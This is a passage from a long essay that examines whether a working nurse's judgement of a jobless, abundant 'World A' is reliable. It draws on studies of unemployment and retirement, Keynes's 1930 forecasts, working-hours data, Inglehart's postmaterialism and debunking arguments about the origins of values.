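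The recovery is also hard to interpret. For 258 people, the researchers had figures from the last year in a job. Average satisfaction was 6.31 then, 6.25 during unemployment and 6.61 after retirement, so it rose far more at retirement than it had fallen after the job loss. Perhaps satisfaction was already low in the last year at work because people could see the dismissal coming. When the researchers tracked changes in each person's satisfaction over many years and allowed for other changes, they found that the last spell of unemployment lowered it by about 0.29 points for men and 0.25 for women.

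Hetschko and colleagues weakened their claim over time. In 2011 they said that failing to meet the norm was "solely responsible" for the lasting loss of well-being from unemployment. VoxEU's *how retiring makes unemployed happier*, their summary for a wider audience, attributes most of the long-term psychological harm to loss of identity. In the poster, they say that it explains the harm "at least to some extent". The last wording fits the evidence best. Before retirement, the unemployed were 1.05 points less satisfied than the employed, and retirement closed only about a third of that gap. Much of the rest may be due to differences in health, income and temperament that existed before they lost their jobs.

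The study is still useful to the nurse, because World A would put everybody in the pensioner's position. If she bases her view of life without a job on the unemployed people she has met, she should allow for their shame, which may not exist in World A. Hetschko and colleagues also cite earlier work by Knabe and others, which found that unemployed people had roughly as good a day as employed people. The unemployed people felt sadder doing the same activities, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. But they were much less satisfied when asked about their lives as a whole, which is when people are most likely to compare themselves with what others expect.

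But many people think that a pensioner of 65 has done her share and earned a rest, and a 30-year-old in World A could not say that. The people who retired from unemployment had often worked less than others and gained anyway, so perhaps a long record of work is unnecessary. Still, they had joined a category that most other people had worked to enter. Nobody has yet observed a society in which young people also have that kind of exemption from work.

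### Sounding like a good person

Hanson claims in *Choices* that people talk about the far future partly to make a good moral impression. If he is right, the nurse may call World A empty partly to show her listeners that she doesn't shirk work.

Hanson's own summary of the survey by Bain and colleagues makes this less likely. He says people cared little about laziness or skills in future societies, and only a bit more about self-discipline. If people talk about the future to show respect for norms in general, the norm against laziness should have mattered more, given how much credit people give for effort. If he replied that kindness is the safest virtue to praise because hardly anyone objects to it, his explanation would apply mainly to verdicts about kindness and give no particular reason to distrust what the nurse says about work. A simpler explanation is that people care about kindness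 in a future society because unkind neighbours would spoil almost any life there.

The Swiss referendum is a partial test of Hanson's explanation, because voters mark their ballots in private. Hardly anyone stood to gain or lose much from such a small cut, yet 41% of citizens voted. In the exit poll, 25% of those who supported the cut gave reasons such as the unemployed costing too much or taking advantage of society. These people condemned idleness even though no one could see how they voted. Hanson could say that habits formed around other people persist in the voting booth, and that people also want to look good to themselves. That may well be true, but it makes his explanation much harder to test.

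A better test would be to ask a large group of people to rate World A, after telling a randomly chosen half that their neighbours would see their answers. If both halves gave the same ratings, a wish to impress the neighbours could not explain much. If the half told about the neighbours judged idleness more harshly, the difference would measure how much of their harshness was meant to impress. The same design could test whether people exaggerate when they say they would keep working after a lottery win.

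A verdict given to impress people can still be correct. A man may praise honesty because he wants a job, and honesty is still good. The wish for approval makes the nurse less reliable if it would lead her to call World A empty whatever she learned about it. She can look for this in her own behaviour. If a friend tells her that people in World A have full days and she immediately raises one new objection after another, the facts about World A probably have little to do with her answer.

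### Whether the wish for status is a mistake

People may want respect for its own sake, as they want friendship. If they do, respect is one of their values, and one of the idealised selves from the earlier arguments might still want it. The argument so far has treated social status only as an influence to discount when assessing people's judgements about work.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay asked whether his idealised self would inherit his wish for status, and how that wish would influence its thinking. Carlsmith tends to picture the idealised self as a ghost that looks at the world from outside society. He replied that the ghost would start out wanting status as much as he does, but nobody could admire it in the normal way. It might imagine the admiration of hypothetical peers, or try to win status for the Carlsmith it had left behind. Carlsmith guessed that the ghost would come to see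 him as one creature among a great many and would care less about how he in particular fared.

The commenter was not persuaded. He asked why he should imagine his idealised self that way unless some further fact about value required it, and he was still unsure how idealisation should handle status.

This is a strong reply, because the ghost's loss of interest may come from the detached position Carlsmith gives it. A ghost that could not eat might stop caring about food, but that would not make it a mistake for people to care about food. If the nurse's idealised self went on living on her street, it might learn every fact about World A and still enjoy being respected. Carlsmith accepts that the choice of procedure is up to the person, so he cannot use the detached ghost to show that someone is mistaken if she prefers to consult an adviser who still lives among other people.

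People are likely to differ on whether they endorse their enjoyment of the status that work brings. One nurse may be embarrassed to find that she enjoys being thanked in the supermarket, much as Betty disowned her passion for a cause when she saw that it came from a wish to impress. Another may say that of course she enjoys it, and that it would be odd not to. The evidence on unemployment doesn't show that the second nurse is wrong about her values. If anything, it suggests that losing other people's respect harms people.

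Accepting the wish for respect as a final value still does not justify her verdict on World A. If she works as a nurse because her town respects nurses, the job is a means to respect, and she has to find out what people in World A respect. They may admire a good cook or a patient violin teacher, and she could be either. So whether she disowns the wish for status or embraces it, her verdict does not carry over, as long as any respect would satisfy her.

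Her complaint might carry over if she wants a particular kind of respect. She may want sick people and skilled colleagues to think well of her because she has helped them, rather than want applause as such. Compliments on her cooking would not replace that respect. World A could offer her the respect of skilled people but not of patients, so part of her complaint would be about not being needed, which a change in how people rank one another would not fix.

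She also has to separate what would be good for her from what would be good for everyone. Her high rank is a fair reason for her to want to stay where she is, but it is a poor reason to think her society is better than World A, because somebody else has to rank below her. Acceptance is different, because everyone can have it. If World A removed the shame of unemployment, the people who now feel it would gain, and nobody else would have to take their place.

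The nurse could try to measure her own wish for status by imagining that her town's hospital and patients, and her pay and shifts, stayed the same, but people now admired boatbuilders and thought of nursing as a harmless pastime. If the job would then seem pointless to her, status contributes a lot to the 8 she gives her working life, and if she would feel much the same about going to work, it contributes little.

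## The historical record: how values changed when conditions changed

Societies have changed their views on who should work, sometimes within a lifetime. Around 1930, only about one in ten married women in Britain was in the labour force. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) reports that people widely saw a wife's job as an unfortunate result of need, or as a social problem. Someone from that time might have pitied the nurse, who has a daughter and works 45 hours a week. The nurse would think that person badly mistaken about her life, and people in World A may think she is badly mistaken about theirs.

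In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted what life would be like in the "progressive countries" a hundred years later, and his description is much like World A. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, separates three forecasts in Keynes's essay, about economic growth, working hours and morals. Some have proved much more accurate than others, so it would be a mistake to call the essay right or wrong as a whole.

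### Richer, but still at work

Keynes predicted that living standards would be four to eight times as high by 2030. Adjusted for inflation, the average American had $7,231 a year to spend or save in 1930 and $52,653 in 2025, according to the official data series *Real Disposable Personal Income* (FRED, 2026). That is 7.3 times as much, five years before the date Keynes chose. Crafts puts British output per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level.

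These are averages, and the typical family did less well. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, points out that if the median American family's income grew for a century at its 1947–2012 rate, it would rise only about three and a half times. So Keynes correctly predicted how much rich countries would produce but overestimated how much of it most households would get.

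He also thought a 15-hour week, or 780 hours a year, might be enough to keep people contented. The figures below come from JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese institute's reprint of OECD data. They include part-time workers, and the last column divides the 2024 total by 52 to give weekly hours.

| | Hours in 1995 | Hours in 2024 | Per week in 2024 |
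|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,886 | 1,796 | 34.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1,586 | 1,512 | 29.1 |
| Germany | 1,529 | 1,331 | 25.6 |

JILPT warns that the data are better for comparing one country over time than for comparing countries with each other. But no country in the table is close to a 15-hour week, and American and British working hours have fallen by only about 5% in three decades.

Keynes's prediction looks more accurate if we count hours over a whole life instead of a working week. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5% of his remaining waking hours in paid work. By 2011 the figure was 22.8%, and his expected hours of leisure and housework had risen by 58%, which Crafts thinks is more than Keynes would have predicted. Nearly 70% of the gain came in retirement, because men were living much longer. Some of the gain was housework,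 which men did more of as more married women took jobs. Leisure alone rose by about 42% on Crafts's central estimate.

Keynes dreaded widespread leisure, and long retirements partly test whether he was right to. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown once people no longer had to struggle for a living. His evidence was the well-off wives who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing better to do, and the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at living well. Since then, millions of ordinary people have spent years in retirement, and Crafts reports that this leisure contributes to high life satisfaction among the elderly. Keynes seems to have been too gloomy, at least about people who stop working late in life and whose neighbours think they have earned it.

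### Why the working week stopped shrinking

Keynes divided human needs into two classes. People feel *absolute needs* regardless of what others have, and *relative needs* only if satisfying those needs lifts them above others. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that relative needs might have no limit, because they rise with the general standard of living.

Suppose the nurse works 45 hours a week. Fifteen hours' pay covers her food, heating and rent, and she spends the rest on living as well as her neighbours do. If everybody's pay doubled, she could cover those basic needs in seven and a half hours. But her neighbours would now have bigger kitchens, so she would keep working 45 hours to match them. The surveys of positional goods suggest that many people would recognise this motive.

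The American full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, and then stopped falling. Friedman's main test for any explanation of this is whether it fits the dates. People did not start competing with their neighbours in the 1970s, and work did not suddenly become more pleasant then, although it did become more pleasant over the longer run. Farmers and farm labourers fell from almost half of American workers in 1870 to about 1% today, but most of that decline came well before the week stopped shrinking.

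Friedman argues that most Americans stopped cutting their working hours mainly because of inequality, which kept them from getting the pay rises that would have let them afford to work less. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers outside farming rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but had slipped to $20.13 by 2013.

The timing fits well, but the account also implies that people whose pay did rise should have kept cutting their hours. Crafts found that highly educated British men did more paid work in 2014 than such men had forty years earlier, and more than men with little education. Although this evidence comes from Britain rather than the United States, it weakens an explanation based on stalled pay alone.

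Economists have a standard explanation for why higher pay need not shorten working hours. A raise lets a worker afford more free time, but it also increases the wages she loses by taking each free hour. A lottery prize has only the first effect, which may be why winners do work less. Crafts lists other explanations, including advertising and new products that create new wants. He adds that people who expect a long retirement have to save for it, so they give up some leisure in middle age to have more in old age.

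Several of these explanations could be true together, and they have different implications for World A. If stalled pay and the cost of pensions kept people at work, most of them have never had the choice that Keynes imagined, and their long hours are little evidence of whether they would like it. If their wants grew as fast as their incomes, Keynes was wrong about values, because he expected people in 2030 to be satisfied by roughly what would have satisfied people in 1930. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* mentions similar forecasts by the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the inventor Buckminster Fuller.

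### Do people still admire money?

Keynes thought people had treated some distasteful qualities as virtues because those qualities helped a poor society accumulate capital. He predicted that once accumulation no longer mattered much, people would be free to see the love of money as a possession for what it was, "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and would honour those who knew how to enjoy the day.

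He wrote that people would have to go on pretending that avarice was good for at least another hundred years, because it was useful. He therefore expected the change no earlier than 2030, so nobody can yet say that his forecast was wrong.

American students, by contrast, came to value wealth more over half a century. According to Demo Memo (2019), 42% of new college students in 1966 said that being very well off financially was a very important or essential aim, and 82.5% said so in 2017. Over almost the same period, the share who said this about developing a philosophy of life fell from 86% to 48%.

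More recent polls are mixed. Fortune's *1 in 5 Americans thinks it's 'morally wrong' to be a billionaire* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 63% said being extremely rich was not a moral issue and 18% said it was wrong. Among people under 30, a third said it was wrong, compared with about a tenth of baby boomers. That might have encouraged Keynes. But young Americans also seem more likely than older ones to want great wealth. In The Harris Poll's *Americans and Billionaires Survey* (2024), 67% of Gen Z and 73% of millennials said they wanted to become billionaires, compared with 47% of boomers and older people.

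These surveys asked different people different questions, and none used Keynes's distinction between loving money as a possession and wanting it for what it buys. A student who wants to be well off because she is worried about rent does not have the love of money that he described as a disease. The evidence shows no sign of the change he hoped for, but it does not measure it very well.

### Growing up with scarcity

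Keynes assumed that a society's values follow its economic circumstances. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made a similar idea testable. In work from 1971 onwards, he hypothesized that people care most about what is in short supply, and that their basic values largely reflect the conditions they grew up in. Someone who grew up hungry would therefore go on valuing security after she becomes comfortable.

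Together they imply that values should change a generation or so after conditions do. Inglehart asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two *materialists* and those who chose the last two *postmaterialists*. In surveys of six Western European countries around 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65. Among those born after the Second World War, the two groups were about equal in size.

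Inglehart and his colleagues followed the same birth cohorts through later surveys for more than three decades and found that young people did not simply become materialists as they aged. Each generation's answers moved up and down with inflation, but the younger generations stayed more postmaterialist than the older ones.

Critics replied that the questions partly measured reactions to current events. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt (1991) pointed out that the list mentions prices but not jobs. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the early 1980s, worried people had less reason to choose "fighting rising prices" and could not choose jobs, so the survey counted some of them as postmaterialists. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor (1993) argued that education and current economic conditions explained the answers better than security in childhood did.

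American students are also a problem for Inglehart's theory. Those who started college in 2017 had grown up when income per person was about three times as high as it had been for the students of 1966, yet they were twice as likely to put being well off among their main aims. Inglehart's defenders can reply that average income doesn't measure security, since a family whose pay has stalled may feel insecure even in a rich country. More students from poorer homes may also have been going to college. But the timing of the rise supports the critics. Foster (1983) reported that the share had already reached 68.9% in 1982, so about two thirds of the rise had happened by then. Most of those students were born around 1964 and spent their early childhood in a boom, but they answered the survey during a recession.

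If Inglehart is right, the nurse might disapprove of idlers in World A for the rest of her life, while her daughter sees nothing wrong with them. If his critics are right, the nurse could change her mind within a few years.

### Changing minds or changing generations

Surveys that question new people each time cannot easily show whether individuals changed. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) therefore used panels from the General Social Survey in which the same Americans answered three times, two years apart. They compared a model in which people update their attitudes and keep the new ones with a model in which each person's answers vary around a settled disposition.

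The models differ in how well the first two answers predict the third:

predicted third answer = *a* + *b* × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. If people update, the second answer contains everything useful in the first, and φ is close to 1. If they have settled dispositions, both answers are equally good clues, and φ is about 0.5. Suppose the nurse says in 2010 that people without jobs are lazy, and in 2012 that they are not. If she has changed her mind, the 2012 answer is the better predictor of what she will say in 2014. If she was just in a generous mood that day, the 2010 answer is equally useful.

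Across 183 attitudes and behaviours, the results were complicated but more consistent with settled dispositions, since most changes did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. Americans' opinion of same-sex marriage, for example, changed much too fast to be explained only by younger people replacing older ones.

Newer work has qualified this without overturning it. Ted Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) examined more than 10,000 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999. Slightly more than half of the change over time was better explained by an author's year of birth than by the year of publication, and writers changed less as they got older. Philipp Lersch (2023) used household panels from several countries that ran much longer than Kiley and Vaisey's, and argued that adults do continue to change, including after major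 life events. Kiley and Vaisey's four-year panels may have been too short to detect this, and the people in them had not lived through anything like the arrival of World A.

If values do settle early, the nurse might not become a later judge even after twenty years in World B. The later judges would be people who grew up there. They would not remember wanting free evenings, so no one could compare the two sets of values from having held both, as Mill's judges were supposed to do with pleasures.

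### Foragers, farmers and office workers

Robin Hanson tells a similar story about all of human history. In his account, foragers lived in small bands that shared food, resisted anyone who tried to dominate, and spent a lot of time on play, art and talk. Farming required people to stay put, work harder at duller tasks, obey superiors and plan ahead. This felt wrong to people adapted to foraging, so farming societies enforced the new behavior through religion and pressure to conform. As industry made people rich, the threats behind that pressure became less frightening, and people drifted back towards forager attitudes, with more leisure, tolerance and self-direction.

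Hanson makes an exception for the workplace, where he thinks people today accept more ranking and detailed orders than most farmers would have. They accept this because their incomes depend on it. He therefore expects ems, whose wages are close to subsistence, to return to more conservative, farmer-like values. The same reasoning suggests that World A would move people further towards forager values, and that the nurse's respect for hard work is partly a farmer's value that would fade there.

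He cites surveys showing that people in poor countries put more weight on hard work, conformity and religion, and people in rich ones more on leisure and individual choice. These findings fit his account, but they also fit Inglehart's, so they can be explained without a theory of foragers. The claim about origins is much harder to check, since there are no surveys of foragers from 20,000 years ago. It can also explain opposite results, because rich people who take up leisure can be described as reverting to forager ways, and those who work long hours as protecting an industrial income. Among the lottery winners in Ohio and Iowa, those with bigger prizes did not value work less, although a defender could say that money in middle age comes too late to undo an upbringing in farmer values.

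Hanson also thinks that attitudes change less because of moral progress than people suppose, and more because people adapt to new situations. If he is right, there may seem to be little reason to trust either the nurse or the people of World A.

### Does the cause of a value discredit it?

The inference is that conditions caused the nurse's values and would have caused different ones elsewhere, so her values are unreliable. The philosopher Sharon Street gave a famous argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. *Realists*, who believe that there are truths about value independent of what anyone thinks, have to say how this influence relates to those truths. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had ended up valuing the right things, like a boat drifting with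 the wind and tide and happening to reach Bermuda. Realists can reply that evolution favoured ancestors who saw the truth about value. Street thinks this is poor science because there is a simpler explanation: parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is good independently of anyone's attitudes.

Evolved reactions can track something real. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Its dislike of the taste indicates poison that would otherwise kill it. But biologists can explain why detecting poison helps an animal survive, and Street's challenge is to explain why detecting independent truths about value would also help.

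Street concluded that people should give up realism and accept that value depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing. She did not conclude that everyone's values are worthless. Her argument therefore undermines the nurse's verdict only if the verdict is meant to report an independent truth. The verdict can still be judged by the nurse's own informed values, since that standard already depends on her attitudes.

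Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) examines the more everyday version, in which someone learns that she believes something because of where she grew up or studied. In one of her examples, the philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction about language largely because he had studied at Oxford, and that people of his generation who went to Harvard mostly rejected it. Vavova argues that such a discovery matters when it gives someone good independent reason to think she is mistaken, but that merely lacking independent proof that she is right does not require her to change her mind.

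Suppose the nurse finds that her father's contempt for people without jobs came from newspaper stories about benefit cheats, and that most of the stories were false. She then has a specific reason to expect error. But if she learns only that industrial societies produce people who admire work, she can't count that as evidence of error unless she has some idea of the right attitude to work and can see that industrial societies lead people away from it. If she sets aside every value she has, she can no longer tell whether her upbringing misled her or taught her well.

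The cause of a value can also justify it. The nurse may have come to disapprove of idle colleagues because of scarcity, but scarcity also makes their idleness harmful on her ward, so learning where the value came from does not discredit it there.

People sometimes learn an unflattering explanation of where a value came from and still endorse it. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that empathy began when our ancestors used their own brains as a model to predict how allies and rivals would behave, and that wincing at other people's pain was a side effect. Few people who accept this explanation will want to lose their empathy.

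The same inference applies to the later judge. Abundance would have made the people of World A relaxed about idleness, just as scarcity made the nurse strict. If a value is discredited because conditions caused it, theirs is discredited too, and nobody is left to defer to. Anyone who wants to trust one side more needs evidence that the other side's judgment in particular is distorted. Caplan's prediction that employers in World B would copy workers who never complain is evidence of this kind.

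### How much the past can teach about future values

In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher argues that the future of values deserves systematic study. People who forecast technology often judge the results by today's values, although values have varied greatly over time. He proposes mapping the values people could hold and the ways they could rank them, which he calls an "axiological possibility space", and then asking what might move a society within that space. As an example, he considers how values might shift as societies rely more on individual intelligence, on groups or on machines.

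This requires less from the historical record than projecting a single trend forward does. The nurse could use the map to list several versions of World A, such as one that ranks kindness above skill and another that ranks beauty above both, and check whether her verdict holds in all of them. The map does not show which version is likely, and it can contain only values that somebody has thought of.

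History offers few cases for estimating those likelihoods. Hanson's account has three eras, and industrial countries copied one another, so those countries are not independent trials. *Human Values Are Contingent* credits the Christian belief that God made all people with an important part in the abolition of slavery. It suggests that some other histories might not have led humanity to universal concern for others, but we cannot rerun the last five centuries without Christianity to test this.

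People looking back also favour whichever values won, a worry Forethought raised about the spread of liberal values. Hanson notes that farmers gained material comforts but had less free time than foragers. A farmer's child, who had never known that free time, would have seen mostly the gains. Almost everyone who now looks back at the British attitude to working wives grew up after it had weakened and sees its end as plain progress.

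There is no neutral measure of moral progress by which to judge these changes. The students who came to care more about being well off have moved backwards by Keynes's standard, but the parents of a first-generation college student might see the same change as healthy ambition. More surveys could establish how far attitudes moved and perhaps why, but not whether Keynes or the parents are right, and anyone who tries to decide that will rely on values that also have a history.
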